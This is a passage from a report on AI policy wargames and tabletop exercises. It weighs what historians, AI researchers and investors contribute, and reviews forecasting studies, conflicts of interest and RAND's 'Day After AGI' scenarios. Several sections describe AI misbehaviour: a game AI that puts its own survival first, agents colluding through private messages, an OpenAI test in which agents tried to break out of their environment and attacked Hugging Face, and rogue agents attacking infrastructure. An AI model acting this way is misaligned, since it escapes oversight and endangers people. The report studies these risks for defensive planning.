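He also found that officials used them badly, choosing cases for superficial likenesses and then clinging to them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out how Korea differed from Vietnam. In Korea the United States had a UN mandate, allies who sent troops, a stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel. Ball had more or less listed the differences, as May's sheet requires, two decades before *Thinking in Time* appeared, and he lost the argument. A list of differences has little effect on a president who already believes in the likeness, and there is no obvious reason a historian would have done better.

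For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had made about 82,000 probability forecasts. They typically assigned probabilities to three outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. On average the experts scored worse than they would have by giving all three outcomes equal odds. Specialists did barely better than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", beat the "hedgehogs" who relied on one big theory, but statistical models beat both.

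Tetlock's results make it unwise to assume that someone who knows a lot about the past can predict what will happen next. But few of his experts were historians, so the results don't show that historians in particular forecast badly.

Defenders of applied history reply that historians don't need to predict anything. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), people tend to judge foreign crises by the events of their early adulthood or by the latest case that looks similar, and someone who knows history has more cases to choose from. Allison and Ferguson also don't claim to predict the future. They thought the Obama administration saw the Islamic State as a new version of al-Qaeda, and they collected 50 earlier groups of brutal fanatics for comparison, including the Bolsheviks. The success of Tetlock's foxes gives this reply some indirect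 support.

But a longer list gives people more cases to pick from when they want to justify what they already meant to do, and busy officials may remember only the headline. Allison's team found 16 rivalries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and Allison named the pattern the Thucydides Trap. At a Hoover Institution webinar in 2026, John Bew, a historian who advised four British prime ministers, described the first note he saw on entering government in 2019. It summarized the world's foreign policy problems for the prime minister, and its advice was to avoid the trap, but Bew thought matters were more complicated.

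At the same webinar, Ferguson made a bolder claim than the one in the manifesto. He said that his advisory firm, Greenmantle, scores all its forecasts every year and aims to get 66–75% of them right. He admitted to some misses, including a recession he had wrongly expected in 2023. Most historians don't keep score, but a success rate means little unless outsiders can see how hard the questions were, and Greenmantle's reports to clients are not public. Someone who predicts every month that the British monarchy will survive another month will do far better than 75%. Tetlock compared his experts' forecasts with those of simple rules for this reason.

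Bew also said that when he was working on Britain's new security strategy, the Ministry of Defence took about six weeks to find him a copy of its 1997 review. A historian who can find such a document and explain why an earlier government chose as it did is useful to a government even without forecasting anything.

### Historians in AI exercises

There is very little public record of historians playing in AI exercises. Neither the published breakdown of the Intelligence Rising games nor TIME's account of the Paris session is detailed enough to show whether any player was a historian. The Hoover Institution's Applied History Working Group, chaired by Ferguson, brings scholars together with policymakers and business people, but its stated work is research and discussion. Henry Kissinger is a slightly better example, from the Cold War. He had written his doctorate on European diplomacy after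 Napoleon and was on Nitze's list of proposed players for the Berlin game.

For now, the case for inviting historians rests on their work outside these exercises. They would probably be most useful before play, checking the scenario and writing a short issue history for the players, and in the debrief, asking which differences from past cases the players had overlooked. During the game, a historian playing a defence minister has to make quick decisions with poor information, and archival research does little to prepare them for that.

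## What AI researchers and investors contribute, and the interests they bring

AI researchers are far more visible in these exercises than historians, and they design some of the exercises themselves. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, runs a game that grew out of *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems become better than people at AI research, build ever stronger successors, and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His friend Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in January 2025, played in the game that year.

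### A researcher plays the AI

Adler's session had twelve players and lasted five hours, with each half-hour round covering a few months of the scenario. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out* (Goldman, 2025) lists the roles, none of which is an investor. They included the US president and chief of staff, the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its rivals, AI safety teams inside and outside the companies, and the public and press.

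Adler played the AI. The organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so, as Adler explains, a dice roll determined his character's values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other players asked this character for advice on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). Then a second player joined as a rogue Chinese AI, and Adler came to think that competition between AIs might be a bigger problem than conflict between AI and people. Goldman doesn't report how the game ended.

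Adler concluded that people need to monitor the messages AI agents send each other, because agents that can communicate may collude. Adler also concluded that companies should treat a powerful AI as a possible insider threat, with controls that work even if the AI intends harm. An official in the same role might have noticed the rivalry between the AIs, but it takes someone who knows how agents work to turn that observation into a proposal about communication channels.

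The organisers put the second AI into the game, so the rivalry is poor evidence about what real AIs will do. Later events have given more support to the warning about messages. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test improvised a message board, tried to break out of their test environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

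Technical knowledge also helps players work out what sort of crisis they are in. *The Endgame*, a game by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players at a trial in Berkeley. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer who attended, some of them weren't sure whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence acting for itself or a group of people misusing powerful models. The answer changes what a government should do next, because it can arrest people but not a superintelligence.

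### How realistic the game is

Critics of *AI 2027* thought its timeline too fast and doubted that AI could improve itself at such a runaway pace. Adler told Goldman that scepticism was understandable, but he called the scenario "the clear state of the art", the product of months of research and interviews. He also said that its forecasters don't claim it will definitely happen.

Another player of an AI Futures game was less satisfied. In a comment under *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, this player compared it with a similar game that took an hour and a half instead of more than six, and thought they had learned roughly as much from each. In both games, the player wanted rulings that responded accurately to people's inventive strategies, but the results depended on quick decisions by a game master who was short of time. This complaint is about what happens after the game begins, whereas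 Adler was defending the forecast it starts from, so both could be right. The game may start from a well-researched forecast and then rely on improvisation for several hours.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz played an earlier version at a conference in 2024. In *AI #92*, Mowshowitz (2024) recounts that he represented OpenAI as its chief executive, Sam Altman, until Altman lost a power struggle on a die roll, and that he then played Elon Musk. At one point his team tried to warn the president that the AI might not be safe, but the president was busy with geopolitics and never answered, which Mowshowitz enjoyed as a realistic touch.

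The game ended well, but Mowshowitz credits another die roll, which had given the AI almost ideal values. He thinks bad values are far more likely in such a scenario and would have led to disaster whatever the players did. The pause the players agreed to near the end was too loose to have worked. He also noticed that much depended on technical assumptions, especially about when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive. Whoever sets that date largely decides how long the human players stay in charge, and a former ambassador playing the game has little basis for disputing the date.

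He had heard that only one group resembling national security professionals had played the game, and that it had reached a rather hopeful result. This is hearsay about a single session, and he wanted to see whether it would happen again.

### What investors know and control

*The Endgame* included investors as a three-person team called "Capital". The designer who wrote about the trial liked the idea but thought that investors should act as individuals. One might sell Google shares to buy into OpenAI while another cared only about military AI, and each stake should give its holder some say over what the company does. Some investors also have their own games. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has a simulation for its retreat in which five teams play out an AI race and a language model acts as game master. Its makers advertise that it has no dice and no luck. The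 outcome therefore depends on the model's output, and how the model produces that output is harder to inspect than a die.

A real investor could tell the other players about funding conditions. A company's backers know roughly how many months of cash it has, what it must achieve before it gets more, and who might step in if a government delayed its next product. If the cabinet team orders a six-month halt to training, an investor may be the only person in the room who can say whether a smaller AI company would survive it.

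During due diligence, the checks they make before buying a stake, investors may also see customer contracts, spending plans and records of security failures. Officials usually can't see these documents or the funding terms while a company is private. They can demand some of them in an investigation, but that is slow and they have to know what to ask for. A stock market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, makes some of this information public. Investors in private companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, so in an exercise they can share their general experience but not a particular company's figures.

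Officials see part of how insurers deal with AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. State regulators see such requests, but they are less likely to see how an underwriter judged a particular AI company or which customers an insurer turned away. Two of the groups that played Intelligence Rising were insurers, who could have supplied such information.

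Market reaction is the least private of the four. Finance ministries and central banks watch the same prices as everyone else, so an investor can add only a guess about why prices moved and who will sell next. Even professionals have interests that can shape their guesses. In Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026), the reporter Madison Mills compares online newsletters to the reports of short sellers, who profit when a share falls. She also notes that the major banks were all competing at the time to handle big AI share listings. A bank that wants to handle a company's listing has a reason to soften its criticism of that company.

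Knowing these things does not give investors control over them. If Jaan Tallinn is right that investors have little influence over the leading AI companies, a "Capital" team with a veto over OpenAI would be unrealistic. Investors probably have more influence over smaller companies.

### Whether AI experts forecast better

Organisers would have another reason to invite AI researchers if those researchers could also forecast better than other people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested something close to this. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found experts to be poor forecasters, helped to run it. The tournament brought together "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate and disease. Participants worked in teams, argued, and competed for prizes. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope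 that the specialists' knowledge and the forecasters' skill would lead them to the same answers, but the two groups did not converge.

Their final forecasts on AI were far apart. The table lists the tournament's medians, from the 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, above newer medians from a survey panel. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

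| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% | not shown |
| 2022: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | not shown |
| 2026: an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| 2026: the US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% | not shown |

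Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that specialists did about as well overall as superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, and that both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to be wary of dismissing a scenario because it seems too fast.

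The gap between AI experts and generalists over catastrophic risk has at least two possible explanations. The experts may understand dangers that generalists miss, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI took part in two months of structured argument. The groups remained far apart, so missing information was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

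The newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that it presented guesses about what other panelists would say as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected the report. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered large-scale harm. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than the experts about an event that kills 50 people. That doesn't mean they have become more pessimistic about extinction.

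The same round shows how much experts' views of danger depend on the speed of progress. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by that year. An exercise that assumes rapid progress therefore settles much of the argument about danger in advance.

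AI systems now compete with both groups of forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems equal or beat the best people on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. An organiser who wants the odds of an election result no longer needs to invite a forecaster to get them.

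Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do. A conditional forecast predicts what will follow if something else happens, such as whether China will blockade Taiwan if the United States blocks chip exports. Policy exercises consist almost entirely of such forecasts, which are hard to score because the condition is usually never met. So there is still no good test of whether AI researchers make them better than other players do. The safer reason for inviting researchers is that they can explain what AI systems can do now.

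### Shares, salaries and donors

The people who can best explain an AI system often work for the company that built it. Many own shares in the company, and other researchers depend on grants from donors with strong views about AI. The resulting bias is harder to allow for because it can run in either direction. A researcher with shares may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous model sounds powerful or because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals more.

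Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends policy toward its own interests. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers take up, 13 described direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control over information. These counts reflect experts' perceptions and don't measure how far any law changed, but they suggest that experts may worry less about open lobbying than about companies' influence over which issues get considered. People who write exercise scenarios also choose which issues participants consider.

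Later events fit several of these channels. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Two months later, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, which Anthropic denied.

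The Hugging Face attack is a more concrete example of control over information. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Fortune reports that they had six days on site and could examine only the attack itself, not the agents' earlier attempts to break out or what happened after the company discovered the attack. They had no access to the internal model largely responsible, and OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Some of these limits may have had good security reasons, but an organiser building an exercise on the incident has to rely on what the company chose to show.

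People's interests don't determine everything they say. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in February 2026 several AI company insiders went public with grave concerns about their technology, and some quit in protest. A warning that costs the speaker a salary can still be mistaken, but it deserves more weight than one that helps the employer raise money.

Charitable money raises a similar dispute. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said that the network drew Congress's attention from present harms, such as biased software, to remote catastrophes,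 and that the rules it favoured could entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme supplied technical knowledge the government badly lacked and was not meant to promote a particular policy.

The reply is right about the shortage, and paying for a fellow is not the same as dictating advice. But a donor can still influence policy by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. These fellowships also make it harder to classify the participants in an exercise, because a fellow from a senator's office would probably take part on the government side even though a private foundation paid their salary.

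Forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, a firm that sells the work of superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute overstated how soon superforecasters expect AI to beat them. The firm may well be right, but it would lose business if AI forecasts replaced human ones.

### When the company is the host

Companies also hold their own exercises. On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water, and they expected the public and politicians to turn on them. The executives assumed that Democrats would gain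 power in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut AI down, but would be hindered by a fragile economy, a Congress ill-equipped to handle the issue, and open models that anyone can already download.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi calls the work "gaming out" and "red-teaming", which could mean role play or an ordinary planning meeting, so it may not be a tabletop exercise.

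AI companies should plan for their own accidents, as airlines do. In Curi's account, though, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. A government rehearsing the same cyberattack would presumably start with how to restore the water supply.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024, with more than 50 participants, including staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Palantir. The agency set the problem, an attack on an AI system, and used the four hours partly to find out whom to call at each company, as Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes. The lessons were to go into a published guide. Like the companies' planning, the exercise involved some secrecy, since CISA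 withheld the details of the incident. It differed from the companies' planning in who chose the question and who received the answers.

Campaigners who host a game also change its question. *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that 19 leaders of the animal movement adapted the AI 2027 game in Warsaw in September 2025 to explore what would happen to animal welfare. During the game, wars and food shortages kept pushing animal welfare aside. They published this discouraging result, whereas a company that found flaws in its own emergency plan would have good commercial reasons not to disclose them.

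One advantage of having a company as host is that it knows what its unreleased models can do. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The experts on the forecasting panel were much less alarmed. They gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply very roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The insiders may have had smaller events in mind, or Curi may have spoken to the most worried among them. But they may also know something the panel doesn't, in which case officials need to hear it and see the evidence before any such event.

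### Disclosure, balance and separate briefings

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Organizers could list each participant's employer, shares and main funders in the same record as the reasons for the invitation. That helps readers, but it may help the participants less. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), the psychologists Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

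Balanced invitations deal with the problem more directly. An organiser can pair a company researcher with an academic who has no shares, and an investor in a leading AI company with one who has backed its competitors. People with opposing interests have a reason to challenge each other's claims in front of the other players. But two researchers and two investors take a third of the seats in a twelve-player game. A pair chosen for balance on one question may also agree on another, as when two researchers who disagree about regulation both assume that superintelligence is close.

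Organisers can also separate briefing from playing and judging. A company researcher would explain before the game what current models can do and answer technical questions during it, while people without a stake in the company make the decisions and rule on the moves. Safety rulings are harder to separate this way, because most people expert enough to make them have a stake. Two or three researchers from different employers could instead independently write down the odds before play, such as the chance that a hastily trained AI has bad values. The facilitator then rolls dice against those odds, and the after-action report lists them. If the researchers disagree widely, the organisers can run the game again with another researcher's estimate.

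## What officials and outsiders concluded in comparable exercises

Most of the exercises described so far are hard to compare. Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 game and CISA's rehearsal at Microsoft differ in their rules, length and scenarios, and any of these differences could explain why their players reached different conclusions. RAND's "Day After AGI" series comes closest to a common method, because RAND has put many groups through the same kind of two-hour crisis.

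### Two hours, two turns

The format is older than the current worry about AI. RAND used its "The Day After ..." exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a crisis set around the turn of the century, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia. Senior national security figures played it alongside outsiders representing telecommunications and information systems companies.

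*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version, in which ten to sixteen players meet as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players need no preparation. They represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate the person who runs it.

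In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

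Nobody plays China or the AI in RAND's series. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players can't prevent the second crisis by handling the first one well. The series is therefore a poor way to study how rivals react to each other, which is the purpose of Intelligence Rising, but a better way to learn what advisers want to know and what they wish they had.

RAND's notetakers record the questions the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wanted, and the "playbooks", or plans written in advance, that they thought were missing. The notetakers also write down needs that a discussion only implies, so the findings are partly RAND's interpretation. For example, if players argue for half an hour about who attacked them, the report may list a need for faster attribution even if nobody asked for it.

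The three headings also reflect Smith and colleagues' view that the United States is more likely to make AI policy in response to crises than ahead of them. A player who thinks the government should have stopped the dangerous system from being built has little chance to say so, except in a backcast.

In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported that the team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had spent more than 1,400 player hours in them, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The three American government scenarios below account for 20 of those runs.

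Donors who worry about advanced AI paid for some of this work. Smith and colleagues list Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among them, and state that donors do not influence RAND's findings. As with the congressional fellowships, donors are more likely to influence the choice of subject. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI when designing their scenario.

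### Advising an American president

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, summarises six runs of the exercise. In the scenario, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that its system has crossed a threshold that the company regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

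Players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable, which rested on technical assumptions, and the American company's announcement, in which the company had an obvious interest. They then debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

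Players' advice on China depended mostly on two judgements. One was whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. Players who thought it would were more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. They also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The other judgement was how dangerous AI itself is. Players who minimised the danger wanted to slow China or speed up the United States. Those who took it seriously were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

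Predd and colleagues sort the two camps by what they feared, without linking either camp to officials or outsiders. Both camps advised the same imaginary president on the same facts. Their disagreement resembles the dispute between Niall Ferguson and his critics over whether China would bargain. More information about AI alone would not settle the camps' disagreement, because the players also disagreed about how much a lead was worth.

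Robot Insurgency is clearer about who took part. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and seizing factories, and they don't communicate.

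Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. Officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries. The other players were analysts from RAND, other think tanks and universities. The combined published figures show how much the groups differed.

| Run | Current or former US officials | RAND and other analysts |
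|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at the levels RAND counted. In three of the four runs, the imaginary cabinet consisted mostly of analysts.

The biggest question for the players was who had attacked. If it was China, they thought the attack was an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. The United States can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would be seriously harmful. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

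They also didn't know which systems to switch off. They had no list of the most vulnerable ones, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies own most of what they wanted to shut down, and some of the robots might be imports, so the government would need help from firms at home and abroad. Their ideas for a counterattack against the rogue AI ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

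Smith and colleagues pool the results of the four runs but often mention in how many runs a point came up. This allows a rough comparison between the eleven current and former officials in the fourth run and the other three groups, which were mostly analysts rather than officials. All four groups worried about attribution and further attacks, and doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown. All four also wanted a way to strike back at the AI, backups for essential services, and cooperation with other countries, including a back channel to China.

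This is some of the best evidence available, but it comes from only one group made up entirely of officials. The outside analysts were also fairly close to the subject, since RAND invited them for their knowledge of AI and national security. None of the categories in the table covers a union officer, an investor or a rights campaigner.

Two of the groups discussed how the public would react. At first they mainly wanted to prevent panic. After they learned that the AI was the attacker, some players thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. They agreed that the government needed a message for the public but disagreed about what the public should do. Two groups also raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into everyday products.

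*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results, from ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI only helps people who could already make biological weapons or also enables people who couldn't. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The second question depends partly on the first. If only skilled groups can use AI's help, intelligence agencies have a fairly short list of groups to watch, but if beginners can use it too, watching known groups won't be enough and the case for restricting the models is stronger. Restrictions also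 have drawbacks, and players weighed security against scientific and commercial progress.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government could adopt them without first settling the argument about AI. The players in Robot Insurgency had looked for the same kind of measure when they couldn't identify their attacker.

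### Senior officials in three European countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a test of officials alone. In one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. RAND's European branch developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They based the material on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so researchers who weren't playing still influenced what the officials saw.

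In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an advanced AI model, for a wave of cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. This makes the scenario more awkward for a government than an attack from abroad. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anybody can download this model and run it on their own machines, so any hold the ministers had over FlowGPT's maker is now of little use.

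The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary law-enforcement problem. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance for the number or kind of attacks that would trigger an emergency response. They also couldn't decide what to protect first, because they lacked a basic review of how exposed their infrastructure was.

Their other difficulty was that most of what they knew about FlowGPT came from its maker, whose risk assessments were voluntary and possibly biased. They wanted independent experts who could test models for the government. They thought the public money that had caused the embarrassment could also help, because a government that funds or buys a model can demand information in return.

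The American players had also doubted a company's word in Two Moonshots, but in Robot Insurgency many of them saw AI companies mainly as a source of scarce talent. The scenarios probably explain much of this difference, because a rogue AI makes the companies look like a source of help, while FlowGPT's maker is part of the problem.

The Europeans agreed that they needed other countries' help and that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. On public communication, they found that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than general warnings.

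### Playing business and civil society leaders

RAND has also run the same kind of exercise with roles outside the cabinet. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, a Society Speaks discussion page from April 2026, describes a series of exercises in which players "took on roles as business and civil society leaders" to deal with challenges arising from AI. Playing a role is different from holding the job, since a former deputy secretary who plays the head of a trade union may think harder about layoffs than she would in a cabinet role, but has no members to answer to afterwards.

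In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (June 2026), Cibralic, Predd and Girven describe three roles for organisations outside government, drawing on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews with people in business and civil society, and a literature review. They start from the view that governments alone probably won't manage the risks of advanced AI in time, because private firms do most of the leading work, the technology moves faster than regulation, and many of its effects occur in places that governments don't directly control.

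The first is to manage technical and operational risks where they arise. Leading AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could each set up a separate risk team, with a formal route for raising concerns. They could also write safety cases, which are documented, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A smaller firm could start by making one executive responsible for AI and listing where the firm uses it. It could then pick out the riskiest uses and make sure a person can override the system when a decision has serious consequences.

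The second role is to make safety profitable. Large customers could write safety requirements into their contracts. Investors could check a company's safety practices before buying shares, and insurers and industry groups could set their own standards. More careful developers would then win business more easily, and common standards would spread from one market to another.

This role depends on how much influence these organisations have. Tallinn's doubts about investors apply here, and insurers that exclude AI risks cannot offer careful customers a discount. Large customers may have more influence, at least where they can choose among several similar models.

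The third role is to keep society stable and maintain public trust while AI changes people's lives. Employers, unions, charities, professional bodies and community organisations could plan for job losses, pay for retraining, and help local areas withstand shocks. They could also give people credible information about AI's risks and benefits. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted the government to prepare messages for the public. Cibralic and colleagues would give some of that work to organisations that people already deal with. This could be an advantage in a crisis that the government had helped to cause, as in the FlowGPT scenario.

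All these actions are feasible under existing law. Cibralic and colleagues separate the minimum that one organisation can do alone from steps that need coordination. This distinction is useful because firms may not volunteer for measures that put them at a disadvantage. A firm loses little by naming a responsible executive, but delaying a product until its safety case is finished is expensive if a competitor doesn't wait. The more expensive measures therefore probably need an agreement among firms or a government rule.

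The researchers built the three-role framework themselves, from interviews and reading as well as from the games. It is therefore weaker evidence of what players concluded than the lists from Robot Insurgency, where Smith and colleagues tie most points to a number of runs.

### Officials, researchers and companies in one room

At a workshop in Ottawa, officials and outsiders worked together and spoke as themselves. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held the one-day event on 26 March 2025 under the Chatham House Rule. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

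This was a scenario workshop, in which participants did not play roles or advise a president. They received a background paper beforehand and considered five scenarios for the world in 2030. The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

In the mildest scenario, AI stalls near its present level, and the main worries are criminal misuse and slow adoption. In the next, AI is more advanced but still short of AGI. Users can mostly control it, but society depends on it too heavily and people gradually lose their part in decisions. Two scenarios involve superintelligence that its owners can control. The danger is a war fought at machine speed if several rivals have it, and global tyranny if only one does. In the last scenario, nobody can control the superintelligence, and humanity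 may not survive.

The overall finding was that governments should prepare for all of these, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants' recommendations went well beyond emergency planning and included arms control agreements among the leading AI powers, limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch decisions, and checks to prevent a chief executive, a political leader or a single country from using AI to seize power. Another was to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a "legitimate and qualified" process had judged the risk tolerable. Countries without leading AI companies could lay the groundwork for agreements that the United States and China might join later.

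Cass-Beggs and da Mota would have scientists and other experts estimate how dangerous a proposed system is, and a political process decide how much danger is acceptable, ideally after consulting citizens and civil society. This division is close to Collins and Evans's separation of technical knowledge from political stake. The workshop's participants recommended asking civil society about acceptable risk, but they came from government, academia and business, and the organisers had apparently not invited civil society.

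The mixed group produced the most ambitious proposals of any exercise described here, but that doesn't show the mixture was the reason. The executive summary combines the discussion with existing literature, and participants don't necessarily agree with all of it. Its two writers also worked for a CIGI initiative whose purpose is to advance international governance of AI. They invited participants to comment on a draft, which is a useful safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how many of the thirty participants supported a ban on superintelligence.

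### The conclusions side by side

The table summarises what each group saw as the problem, what it most wanted done and who it thought should do it. Viral Uplift names better biological surveillance as the top priority, and the Ottawa report names an immediate start on preparations. For the other reports, the entry on what the group most wanted done condenses a longer list.

| Exercise or study | Who took part | The problem | The urgent action | Who should act |
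|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Players advising a US president | Whether to believe claims about AGI, and whether the first country to build it keeps its lead | Find out what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and agree how government and companies will work together | The US government, with AI companies |
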